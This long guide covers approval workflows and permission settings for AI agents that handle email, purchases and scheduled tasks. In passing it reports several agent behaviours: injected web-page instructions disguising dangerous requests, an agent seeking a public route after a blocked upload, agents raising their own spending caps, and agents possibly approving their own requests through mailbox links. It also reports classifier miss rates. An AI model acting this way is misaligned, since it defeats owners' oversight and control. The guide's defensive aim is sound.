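Aident AI's *AI Agent Approval Workflow*, a guide from a company that sells tools for agents, says the approval screen should take its contents from the request that the server is about to send. If the model writes the description instead, hidden instructions in a web page can make a dangerous request sound routine. Using the request also protects against the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that has confused two clients will probably describe its email as going to the right one, but the screen will show the wrong client's address.

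An owner can miss some mistakes even when reading the full text. A price quote of $1,400 looks normal to an owner who doesn't remember that the price should be $2,400. The harness could place the firm's price list next to the draft, or mark any recipient the firm has never written to. Such aids raise d for the mistakes they address, but they also give the owner more to read.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. If the harness emails an approval link and the assistant can read that mailbox and open links, it could do so. Meta says Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox, which addresses a similar problem. The firm's approvals should go to an app or account that the assistant can't reach.

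### One approval for one action

The UT Austin lecture ties each approval to one exact action. Under that rule, if the owner approves an email quoting a client $2,400 and the assistant changes the figure to $1,400 before sending it, the approval doesn't cover the changed email. The lecture contrasts this with an agent given the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and full access to the live system. That agent decides whose grades to change and whom to notify while it is already making changes, so nobody can review the details beforehand.

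For the firm's email, the lecture's method would work as follows:

1. The assistant prepares the email, and the harness stores a fixed copy.
2. The harness computes a hash of the sender, recipients, text and attachments together.
3. The owner reads that copy and approves it. The harness records the hash, the owner's identity, an expiry time and a random number that identifies this approval.
4. Just before sending, the harness computes the hash again and refuses if it has changed.
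5. The harness checks the expiry time, marks the random number as used and sends the email.
6. It keeps a receipt of what it sent and who approved it.

In the lecture's example, an approval expires 15 minutes after the person gives it, because circumstances can change while the email stays the same. If the client cancels the project ten minutes after the owner approves the quote, the quote is wrong even though the approval has not expired and the hash still matches. The harness should therefore also check any facts the decision relied on, such as whether the client has written again. If one of them has changed, the assistant has to prepare a new email and ask again.

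An approval can expire a set time after it is given without limiting how long the person takes to answer the request. Aident AI notes that a review can take days and advises storing the pending request so that a restart doesn't lose it.

Making each approval valid for only one use prevents the assistant from sending the same email twice on one approval. A duplicate can occur even when the model makes no mistake, because the mail service may send the message but fail to confirm it, and the harness may then try again. If the harness marks the approval as used before the first attempt, the second attempt fails. The owner then has to check the sent folder to see whether the email went out, but that is better than sending a client the same invoice twice.

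Anthropic has found that software, too, tends to interpret approvals too broadly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may carry out an action. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but treated an earlier remark from the user as permission. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Comparing hashes avoids this error because it doesn't involve interpreting what the user said.

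Such precision means the owner has to answer more questions. An owner who gets tired of them may prefer a permission that lasts for the whole session, which most products offer. Aident AI suggests allowing a single call by default and choosing "session" or "always" only after a deliberate review, because the next call may have a different recipient or contents. A standing permission is reasonable when the recipient and contents can hardly vary, as with a delivery confirmation that follows a fixed template and goes only to customers with an open order.

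### Approving a cost and approving an effect

A price on the approval screen can distract from the action's other effects. Aident AI recommends deciding separately whether to accept an action's effect and whether to accept its cost. Its own product charges credits for calls to other services. In a test in August 2026, the company compared reading records from an online database with creating a new one. Both cost zero credits, so a gate based on credits would have treated them alike, but the system rated reading at risk level 1 and creating at level 3.

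Aident AI's system requires separate approvals for spending extra credits and for taking a risky action, so a call that does both needs both approvals. The company sells this system, but its proposed tests are easy to apply to other systems. An owner can approve only the cost of a test action and check that it still waits, then approve only its effect and check again.

Purchases need both decisions too, since a payment within the budget can still commit the firm to a contract or require it to share a customer list. The owner needs to see the total price and remaining budget to decide on the spending, and the seller, goods, terms and any data the firm would hand over to decide on the effect. One screen can present both decisions if it shows all of this and lets the owner accept one and refuse the other.

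Approving a spend request in Stripe's Link wallet doesn't fully control what the agent buys either. The card can enforce the amount, but it can't check whether the agent ordered the book it described or a different one at the same price.

### Approval by reflex

The calculation for the price quote assumed the owner would catch 70% of mistakes. The best available evidence suggests that people who answer many approval prompts catch far fewer.

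Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier post. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. A reviewer who caught every bad command would also approve 97% of them if 3% were bad.

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

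The testers worked in a practice environment, so a mistake would not have damaged anything of their own. An owner reading an email to a client has more at stake, and an email is easier to understand than a shell command. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between people, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was promoting an alternative to manual approval when it published the results. Even so, 13.6% is too low for an owner to assume 70% without testing it.

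The table applies the catch rates to three calls. For the ordinary email, it uses the earlier estimate that one email in 10,000 loses the firm $20,000.

| Call | Average loss without a question | Value of asking if d = 70% | If d = 13.6% | If d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a price quote | $20.00 | $14.00 | $2.72 | $1.00 |
| Ordinary email | $2.00 | $1.40 | $0.27 | $0.10 |
| Returnable $20 purchase | $0.08 | $0.06 | $0.01 | Less than $0.01 |

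At $0.50 per question, an attentive owner should review both ordinary emails and quotes. An owner who catches only 13.6% of mistakes should review only the quotes, because reviewing ordinary email would cost them more than it saves.

Unnecessary questions also make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose the owner reviews 40 price quotes a month and catches 70% of the mistakes. The firm then adds a prompt for each of 100 small purchases, and the owner's catch rate falls to 50%. The new prompts prevent about $4 of losses and take $50 of the owner's time. The additional mistakes the owner misses in the quotes cost 40 × $20 × 0.2, or $160. The firm is about $206 a month worse off.

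People also respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. Strict approval rules can therefore protect users less than moderate ones if they annoy users into turning them off. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this problem in mind when they let Muse carry out low-risk tasks that the user had already authorised.

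Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people often reject a plan just to improve it. But they suggest that people pay more attention when asked about a whole task than when asked to approve another command.

### Fewer questions or an automatic check

An owner can reduce the number of approval requests without giving up much protection, most effectively by removing tools the agent doesn't need. Muse's users, for example, can let it read their email but not send any, which eliminates requests for approval to send email.

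An agent can also ask once for approval of several related actions. An assistant tidying an inbox could show the owner one list of 200 messages to delete instead of 200 prompts. The approval should cover exactly the messages on the list, so that the assistant can't add any later. The owner may only skim a long list, so the harness could put messages from clients at the top and newsletters at the bottom.

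Automatic classifiers can make most approval decisions in the person's place. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks all of the agent's actions except reading files and editing files within the project. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks those. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

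In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so asking the testers added almost nothing. A person who sees only a few important questions might contribute more, but the study didn't test that.

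The classifier did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, a rate low enough that few users would switch it off.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another model graded the severity, which adds some uncertainty.

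The classifier catches some harms that a spending limit wouldn't prevent. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. This is also why a refusal should apply to the effect and not just to one tool, since an agent that can't deliver something one way may look for another.

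Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. Its published data cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works on business email. A classifier could plausibly detect that a message sends private data to a stranger. It is unlikely to detect a wrong price unless it has access to the correct one, and the owner may be the only person who knows that a client is already upset.

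The small firm should therefore first reduce the number of approval requests, then let a classifier check ordinary email, where the owner's attention would probably lapse. Price quotes, contracts and permanent deletions should still go to the owner. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

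Owners can also measure their catch rate, d, instead of guessing it. A colleague could occasionally add a deliberately wrong draft to the approval queue, with the harness set never to send it. If the owner approves six out of ten such drafts, the estimate of d is 0.4. Ten drafts give only a rough estimate, but it is based on the firm's own email and the person who reviews it.

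## What to allow when nobody is there

Suppose the small firm's assistant also sorts the inbox at one in the morning. A client has asked for a price, so the assistant drafts a quote, and the harness holds the email because quotes need the owner's approval. The owner would answer within seconds during the day, but at this hour the approval request goes to a phone that nobody is looking at.

Agenta's *Permissions*, a guide for people who set up agents, illustrates the same problem with the example of a weekly marketing report. The agent reads campaign figures, drafts a summary and posts it to the team's channel. By default, a new agent can read without approval but needs approval to post. In a chat, giving that approval takes the owner a second. If the agent runs at six in the morning, the run waits for approval, and the team has no report even though the agent has done nearly all the work.

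### What happens to an unanswered question

When an unattended agent reaches a risky action, the run may stall, the harness may refuse the call, or the agent may go ahead, depending on the product and its settings. The UT Austin lecture on agent permissions lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that an unattended agent still pauses for permission before doing anything risky.

Anthropic says that a scheduled task running on the user's own computer in its desktop app stops at an approval prompt until somebody opens it and answers. The app also skips a scheduled run while the previous one is still in progress, so a prompt left unanswered on Monday night could presumably cause the app to skip Tuesday's run too. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, which covers office work such as morning briefings, a task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait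 for an answer or finish without the tool. An owner who depends on the result should run the task once to see which happens.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode called dontAsk, which refuses tool calls that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic explains that the session never waits for input, but that the model can't ask clarifying questions either. If the instructions mention a client called Jansen and the firm has two clients by that name, the model has to guess. The owner therefore has to settle such points in the instructions.

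Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, runs scheduled tasks in Autonomous mode by default, so it acts at once and reports afterwards. A new agent starts in Review mode, however, and an owner who has tested it in that mode and then schedules a task could easily miss the difference.

### Five ways to handle the call

An owner who plans for the unanswered question has five main choices. The table applies them to the quote.

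| Choice | What happens at 1 a.m. | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and continue | The assistant gets an error and sorts the rest of the mail | The other work doesn't depend on the action |
| Hold the action in a queue | The quote waits for the owner while the sorting continues | The action can wait a few hours |
| Pause the run | All work stops until the owner answers | Every later step depends on the answer |
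| Alert a second person | A colleague's phone rings | Delay is expensive and the colleague has the authority to decide |
| Authorise beforehand | The quote goes out if it meets conditions the owner has set | The recipient and contents hardly vary |

Refusing a call lets the run continue, but later steps may assume that the call succeeded. For example, the harness might refuse to send an invoice, and the assistant might then tell the team that the client has it. GitHub's system for automated agents addresses this by letting an agent mark an action as dependent on an earlier one, so that it runs only if the earlier one succeeded. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* specifies that actions that were skipped, cancelled or only recorded don't count as successes. If the dependent action fails, however, the system doesn't undo the earlier one.

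An agent may also look for another way to do what the harness refused. In a watched session, Claude Code's automatic check hands decisions back to the person after repeated blocks. In an unattended run, nobody can take over. The action stays blocked, but the agent could keep trying variations all night. It would be safer for the harness to end the run after a few refusals.

When an unattended agent reaches an action that needs approval, queuing the action loses less work than refusing it. Hermiq's *Approvals*, the documentation of a small agent product, describes an inbox where the actions of scheduled agents wait until a person approves them. The drafts folder in email can serve as such a queue, and so can pull requests, which let somebody else review a code change before it takes effect. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro uses agents that work on research overnight and return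 finished pull requests for review by morning. The main danger is a long queue, because an owner who finds 60 items in the morning may approve them by reflex, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of approval prompts.

Pausing makes sense when an agent can do nothing more that is useful without an answer. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a permission request pauses execution until the application returns a response. That would suit an assistant that must know which of two suppliers to use before preparing an order. It would work poorly for sorting mail, where one doubtful message would hold up hundreds of ordinary ones.

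Alerting a second person costs much more than asking someone at a desk. In the earlier calculation, asking about the quote was worth $14 and cost $0.50 of the owner's time. If waking a colleague costs the firm $50 in overtime and goodwill, the quote should wait. A colleague who doesn't know the client will also catch fewer mistakes. The firm also has to give the colleague approval rights in advance. In Azure SRE Agent, for example, only people with the administrator role can approve an action.

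Agenta advises deciding in advance what an unattended agent may do without asking and what it must not do at all. An owner can base that decision on a trial period. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone in the cases the owner always approves. But a few weeks without a visible mistake are weak evidence about rare ones. A fault that appears on one night in ten has a 12% chance of not appearing in twenty nights, and an owner who approves by reflex will miss it even if it appears.

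### A profile that refuses by default

Docker makes a program for running agents. The program labels each tool call as safe, destructive or unknown. Docker's *Permissions* describes four safety modes, and the mode in use determines what happens to calls that no specific rule covers.

| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Balanced | Allow | Ask | Ask |
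| Restricted | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Autonomous | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Restricted mode is for unattended runs. It refuses calls that balanced mode would ask about and is otherwise the same, so an owner can use balanced during the day and restricted at night without reclassifying any tools. All four modes treat an unknown call like a destructive one, so a tool that nobody has labelled doesn't run in restricted mode.

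If the small firm used this mode, its assistant could read mail as long as the mail tool was labelled read-only. It probably couldn't save a draft, because saving one changes something and the program wouldn't classify the call as safe. To permit drafts, the owner would add a rule that allows the draft tool by name. A rule can also depend on a call's details, for example by allowing edits only to files in one folder. If one rule allows a call and another refuses it, the call is always refused.

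The mode has two gaps. If someone has chosen "always ask" for a tool during a session, the program still asks before using that tool in restricted mode, so the run can stall. The program also relies on labels that a tool's maker may have set wrongly. Docker says the mode is not a security boundary and recommends that anyone who needs one use a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

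### Writes that wait until the agent has finished

GitHub's agentic workflows let an agent work on a software project without supervision, for example by correcting documentation overnight. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The system therefore separates asking for a change from making it:

1. The agent runs in a container with read access to the project. It has no passwords and no permission to change anything on GitHub.
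2. To post a comment or open an issue, it submits a request, which a separate program stores.
3. After the agent has exited, automatic checks discard any kind of change that the project's maintainers haven't allowed, enforce a limit on the number of changes, moderate the content, and remove secrets and unwanted web addresses from the text.
4. A separate job with the necessary permission makes the changes that remain.

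A malicious web page that takes over the agent in step 1 can therefore affect only what the agent requests. The checks run after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't react to a refusal by trying something else in the same run.

None of these steps has to involve a person, and depending on its configuration, the system can publish text or even merge a pull request automatically. GitHub's permissions documentation says the separation supports approval gates, but the maintainers have to add one. The automatic checks look for patterns, so they can remove a password from a comment but would let through an insulting or false one. A post like MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh might well have passed.

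Maintainers can use a separate setting, staged mode, to see what an agent would have changed. The agent does its work, but the system replaces every change with a preview that includes the full text. GitHub's *Staged Mode* recommends triggering the workflow with a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the results look right. Maintainers can also stage just one kind of change, such as pull requests, and let comments post normally.

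Staged mode is a good way to preview what the model might write, but unlike a draft that awaits approval, it doesn't let maintainers approve an exact text. Once they are satisfied, they switch staged mode off for later runs, and the model may write something different.

For email, the small firm could copy GitHub's design by giving the night run a mailbox tool that only saves drafts. A separate program would send them only after the owner approved them.

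### The case for failing closed

The UT Austin lecture puts the rule of failing closed in one line of its sample code: "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

Holding an action for approval usually does little harm, and the harm is easy to see. The owner finds the held draft in the morning, and the client gets the quote at eight instead of one. A wrong email may do much more harm, and the owner may not hear about it for weeks.

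Mistakes also accumulate when nobody is watching. An owner at the desk can stop the assistant after the first quote with an outdated price, but overnight the assistant might send that price to fifteen clients. The Davos agent made its promise only after a long exchange of messages, and during the day its user might have read the first few and stepped in.

Security is another reason not to give an assistant more freedom when nobody is there. If it could do more at night than during the day, an attacker who wanted to exploit it with a malicious email would send the email at night.

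A refusal can also preserve most of the work. The lecture recommends that a blocked action return a short packet with the reason for the refusal, the situation at the time, and a proposed next action that the system has prepared but not taken. For the quote, the owner would find the client's question, the draft, the price list used for it, and a note that only the approval is missing.

### When delay does the damage

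Failing closed is the wrong rule for an action that prevents a growing loss. The earlier test for asking a question compared its value with the cost of the reviewer's time, c. Let w be the average cost of waiting for an answer. Holding a call is then worthwhile only when:

q·L·d > c + w

Here q is the chance that the call is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches it. For the quote, the left side is $14, so holding it is right as long as the delay costs less than $13.50. The delay is likely to cost little, since few clients who write at midnight mind waiting until 8 a.m. for an answer.

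Now suppose the firm has an online shop whose order page stops working at three in the morning, and the owner gets up at seven. The shop loses $150 an hour, so waiting for the owner costs $600. Restarting the page takes about a minute. If a restart has a 5% chance of causing $500 of further damage, and the owner would notice the problem 70% of the time when asked, asking first prevents an average of $17.50 in damage. Failing closed would cost the shop over thirty times as much as it saves.

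Microsoft's default setting for incident response plans is Autonomous, but the company recommends Review for incidents in production, the systems that customers use. That recommendation works only if an administrator is on call, because otherwise a production system would stay broken until somebody arrived at work.

Deadlines are another exception. Suppose the quote is a bid due by midnight. If the firm wins one bid in five and makes $3,000 in profit on each win, missing the deadline costs it $600 on average. Sending the quote unchecked is better than not sending it. But the owner usually knows about a deadline in advance and can approve the bid before going home, so in most cases the agent should ask earlier rather than act alone.

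An outage gives no such warning, so the owner has to decide beforehand which emergency actions the agent may take. There should be few of them, and the owner should already understand their effects. For example, allowing one restart of the order page a night would be reasonable. The agent shouldn't write to every customer about the outage, because nobody can recall the message, but it could show a fixed notice on the shop's website if the owner has approved it in advance.

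For anything else that can't wait, the UT Austin lecture allows an emergency ("break-glass") route with stricter identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. In the small firm, the agent might phone the owner, who then logs in and acts personally. The agent should not gain wider powers by declaring an emergency, since it may have misjudged the situation.

### Claude's option to send Gmail without asking

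In August 2026 Anthropic's assistant Claude became able to send email from a user's Gmail account, as Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* reported on the 19th. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* put the more controversial part in its headline. The user still had to ask for a reply, but Claude could then send it before the user had seen the text. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, classed the feature as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

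The end-of-October version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that, by default, Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a message. Users can turn this off, but on the Team and Enterprise plans an organisation's owners decide whether members may do so.

By late November Anthropic had limited the default of asking before each email to sessions outside auto mode. In auto mode, Claude can send an email without asking unless an automatic check flags it as risky or the organisation requires approval. Auto mode was becoming the default on several plans, so many users who never changed a setting have probably gone from approving each email to relying on the check, which Anthropic warns "can miss risky actions". Anyone who wants to approve each email can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask".

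The setting matters more for scheduled tasks. In a chat, the user has just asked for the email and will probably see that it was sent. A Cowork task can use the same connections to outside services on a day when nobody has asked for anything. "Always ask" then causes the stall or missing step described above, which gives an owner a reason to switch it off. It is better to have the scheduled task write drafts instead of sending email, which Claude can also do in Gmail.

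Anthropic is stricter about money. Scheduled tasks can't use the accounts a user has linked in its Personal Finance feature. Besides protecting the money, this stops a scheduled task from reading a bank balance and posting it in a company's Slack, as Shane Mac's agent did. But a scheduled task with access to Gmail can still read private mail.

### How a system knows whether anyone is there

In most of these products, someone has to declare a run unattended. The user selects Docker's restricted mode, and Claude Code treats a run as non-interactive when a programmer starts it with a certain command. Such a declaration is reliable for a nightly job, since the harness can detect that a timer started it. It fails when a run begins with the owner at the desk and continues after they leave.

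OpenAI tried to detect a user's absence during a run with a feature called watch mode. At the ChatGPT agent's launch in July 2025, watch mode came on when the agent's browser entered a sensitive site, such as the user's email or bank, and stayed on for the rest of the task. While it was on, the agent paused if the user became inactive or navigated away from the conversation. OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode as other protections improved.

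Watch mode measured activity in a window, which is only a rough sign of attention. A user could keep the conversation open and move the mouse now and then while watching television. Another might follow every step without touching the keyboard, and the agent would pause unnecessarily. An unnecessary pause is only annoying, so a cautious designer would set a short limit on inactivity. Even a perfect detector would show only that somebody is there, and at a shared computer that person might not be the owner.

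The small firm can use a simpler test based on whether the owner responds. The harness treats a run as attended only if the owner started it by hand and has responded within the last ten minutes. If a question goes unanswered for five minutes, the harness switches to the night rules, moves the question to the queue and lets the other work continue. The day rules apply again once the owner answers something. The harness should track the owner's presence itself, because a model could mistake an incoming email for a sign that the owner is there.

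### Permissions that outlast the person who gave them

Permissions that an owner grants while present often stay in force after they leave. In Docker's program, pressing a single key at an approval prompt switches the whole session to autonomous mode. A user might do this to get through a series of dull questions and then go to lunch. While they are away, the agent's calls run without approval unless a specific rule or check stops them. Any helper agents it starts inherit the mode, and the program restores the mode when the user resumes the session.

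Permissions granted during a watched run can also carry over to nightly runs. To avoid stalls, Anthropic advises users of local scheduled tasks to run each new task once, watch for prompts and select "always allow" for each one. Later runs then skip most of those prompts. The user sees only one particular action during the trial, but the permission can cover later actions with different contents. An owner who clicks "always allow" for a harmless test email may be allowing every email the task ever sends. The app lists the saved approvals on the task's page, where the owner can revoke them. That list is worth reading before the first nightly run.

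A scheduled task can get access to a service without the user specifically granting it. In April 2026, scheduled tasks in Anthropic's cloud included all of the user's connected services by default, according to Anthropic. If a user had connected Gmail for use in chats, a task that wrote a nightly report on code changes would also have had access to Gmail unless the user removed it from the task.

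Restrictions given in conversation, by contrast, can be lost. If a user tells Claude Code to wait for a review before publishing anything, the automatic check treats that as a reason to block publishing. But the check rereads the conversation each time, and the harness can remove the instruction when it shortens a long conversation, much as happened with Summer Yue's instruction. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule that blocks the action.

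Some systems could treat silence as approval and, for instance, send a message unless the owner objects within 30 minutes. The value of asking this way depends on the chance that the owner sees the question in time. If that chance is 2% at one in the morning, the question about the quote is worth $0.28 instead of $14, and the firm has in effect authorised the email with a half-hour delay. A short objection period can work well during the day, when the harness has confirmed that the owner is there to object. For payments, Stripe's Link wallet takes the safer approach of letting unanswered requests expire.

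An owner's approval can also be out of date by the time a task runs. Anthropic's desktop app makes up for missed runs, so a task due at nine in the morning may run at eleven at night if the computer was asleep all day. A reminder about an unpaid invoice could then go to a client who had paid at noon. Anthropic suggests writing a condition into the instructions, such as skipping the work after five o'clock. It would be more reliable for the harness to check the time, and before sending the reminder it should also check whether the client has paid.

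The UT Austin lecture includes a similar problem. An unattended tool is ready to publish grades for 120 students, but one score changes after someone approves them. Under the lecture's rules, the tool has to stop and ask again, even though the other 119 grades are the same. If the approver approved each student's grade separately, those 119 could go out on time.

### The firm's rules by day and by night

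The small firm can give each tool class one rule for attended runs and another for unattended ones. Most actions that need the owner by day wait overnight, and the day rule applies when the owner returns. Ordinary email, for example, stays in drafts until morning and then goes through the automatic check, so the owner reads only the quotes and contracts. Permanent deletion is rarely urgent, so the harness refuses it during unattended runs. Team updates also wait for working hours, because the Stockholm café's baristas didn't welcome midnight messages and the firm's staff are unlikely to either.

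Small purchases can go ahead at any hour under the same spending limits. The card issuer enforces a limit of $500 a month whether or not the owner is awake, so in this respect a spending limit works better than an approval step that needs the owner's response. At night, the assistant can buy only from a list of permitted goods and sellers, because nobody will be there to notice an odd order before it ships. The run that makes these purchases also has no access to the inbox, so a stranger's email can't influence them.

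| Class | Tool call | Owner present | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read mail, read the bank balance, search the web | Runs | Runs, but a run with access to mail or the bank balance can't open arbitrary web addresses |
| Private change | Write a draft, move mail to the bin | Runs | Runs, and a morning report lists every message moved |
| Internal message | Post in the team chat | Routine updates run and notify the owner; posts based on mail or the bank balance need approval | Routine updates wait for working hours; other posts wait for the owner |
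| External or permanent | Send email | Ordinary email goes through an automatic check; the owner approves quotes and contracts | Waits as a draft, except delivery confirmations from a fixed template |
| External or permanent | Delete mail for good | The owner approves the exact list | Refused |
| External or permanent | Make any other payment | The owner approves the price and the terms | Waits in the queue and expires if the price or terms change |
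| Small purchase | Buy returnable goods for up to $200 | Runs within the monthly limit | Runs within the same limit, from the owner's list and without access to the inbox |
| Not yet classified | Use a new or changed tool | The owner approves each call | Refused |

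## Limiting and estimating the risk that remains

Under the small firm's night rules, delivery confirmations are the only messages its assistant sends without anyone reading them first. If the firm had customers in other time zones, it might also want the assistant to answer questions such as "Where is my parcel?" overnight. Residual risk is the harm still possible after all limits and gates are in place. For this firm, much of it would come from messages that nobody reads before they are sent.

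Nylas, a company whose software connects programs to mailboxes, recommends letting AI agents send email without review only for narrow, routine purposes such as order confirmations and scheduling acknowledgements. It advises keeping a person involved in anything that commits a business to money, a contract or a legal position.

### Limits on unreviewed messages

A list of permitted recipients limits who can receive a mistaken message. The harness refuses any address that isn't on the list, including addresses in blind copy. An entry that permits a company's whole domain (the part of an address after the @) may include a group address that reaches all the staff. Nylas therefore suggests adding a list of forbidden addresses, such as those of executives and the press, that overrides the permitted list.

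The assistant could still send one client's details to another client on the list. For delivery messages, the harness can prevent this by taking the address from the order, so the model never chooses a recipient. A fixed list doesn't suit an agent that writes to new prospects all day. For such an agent, Nylas suggests dropping the list, keeping the volume caps and having a person approve the first message to each new domain.

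An hourly cap on messages limits how far a fault can spread before somebody notices. Nylas suggests starting with 50 an hour and 200 a day, but a firm that expects 40 messages a night could set the cap at 10 an hour. The harness should count recipients, since one email can go to 200 people. It should also count over the previous 60 minutes, because if the count resets on the hour, an agent can send 10 messages at 1:59 and 10 more at 2:00.

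A cap on the number of messages doesn't limit the damage one message can do. Shane Mac's agent showed his bank balances to his staff in a single post, which a cap of one message a night would have allowed. Likewise, the firm could lose a $20,000 client with the first email of the night.

Fixed templates limit what a message can contain. The model chooses a template and a customer's order, and the harness fills in the name and delivery date from the firm's records. A message can't include a promise of a refund unless somebody wrote one into the template. Adding a field for a personal note would remove most of this protection, because the model could write a promise there. Even with fixed templates, the model can choose the wrong one and, for example, confirm a delivery to a customer who has just cancelled.

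Delayed sending gives the harness time to withdraw a message. If the firm holds each message for half an hour and the customer writes again in that time, the harness can keep the reply as a draft. The delay also makes an emergency stop more useful. Nylas recommends a switch, stored outside the agent's program, that stops all sending within ten seconds while the agent continues to read mail. With the delay, the switch also stops messages written in the previous half hour, which would otherwise have been sent already. The switch still has to be triggered, so at night the firm needs an automatic alarm, for instance for an unusual number of similar messages.

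A line stating that an AI wrote the message makes the recipient less likely to think a person wrote it. With such a line, the officials in Stockholm would have known that no employee had written to them. A customer may also double-check a surprising delivery date if they know that software wrote the message. The line doesn't correct a wrong date or take back disclosed information, and an owner shouldn't assume that it releases the firm from a promise. The line should include a way to reach a person. Giving the agent its own address also lets the owner trace each message to the agent and shut off that one account.

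Withholding private data limits what an agent can disclose. An assistant that answers delivery questions needs the order number, the delivery date and the customer's message, but not the bank balance or the rest of the inbox. Narasimha recommends setting an agent's access separately for each kind of task, so that a product with many uses doesn't have all its permissions at once.

The harness can also restrict sending once an agent has read private data. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a guard that does this unless every destination is on a permitted list. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The guard would have held that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. It would have required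 approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than the simpler rule. The guard caught the additional 11 attacks because it treats opening a web page as a possible leak, so the test provides little evidence about email.

None of these limits helps if the agent can change it. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with access to their owner's email could raise their own spending caps.

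### What an owner can undo

A mistake does less harm if somebody can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what can be done about them afterwards. The examples in the table come from the small firm.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Reading the inbox |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the earlier state exactly | Moving mail to the bin |
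| Compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Returning toner for the price of postage |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a file that only the hosting company can restore |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a client's details to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A public post fails the third condition even if the agent can delete it a minute later.

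*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the difference between restoring and compensating to database research published in 1987 and 1992. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives an example of compensation in which a cancellation message is sent after a mistaken notice. If the firm's assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date, a correction is also compensation, and its value depends on when it arrives, because it can't give back a day the customer has already spent at home.

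*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, notes that messages and payments often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't control what it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes. The survey recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it. If the firm discovers an error in its price list, for example, these links would show which customers received a wrong price, so the firm could write only to them.

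Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools from 20 servers. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. One author reviewed 148 of these draft labels, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter, so the true number of irreversible tools is uncertain and may be higher.

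Restoring an earlier state can do new damage. In experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other writer's work. A method that compared the versions kept the later work, and when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The same problem arose in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added.

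An undo that works in one situation can fail in another. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from a more elaborate editor. The firm should test an undo with the program it uses and check that undoing an action preserves later work.

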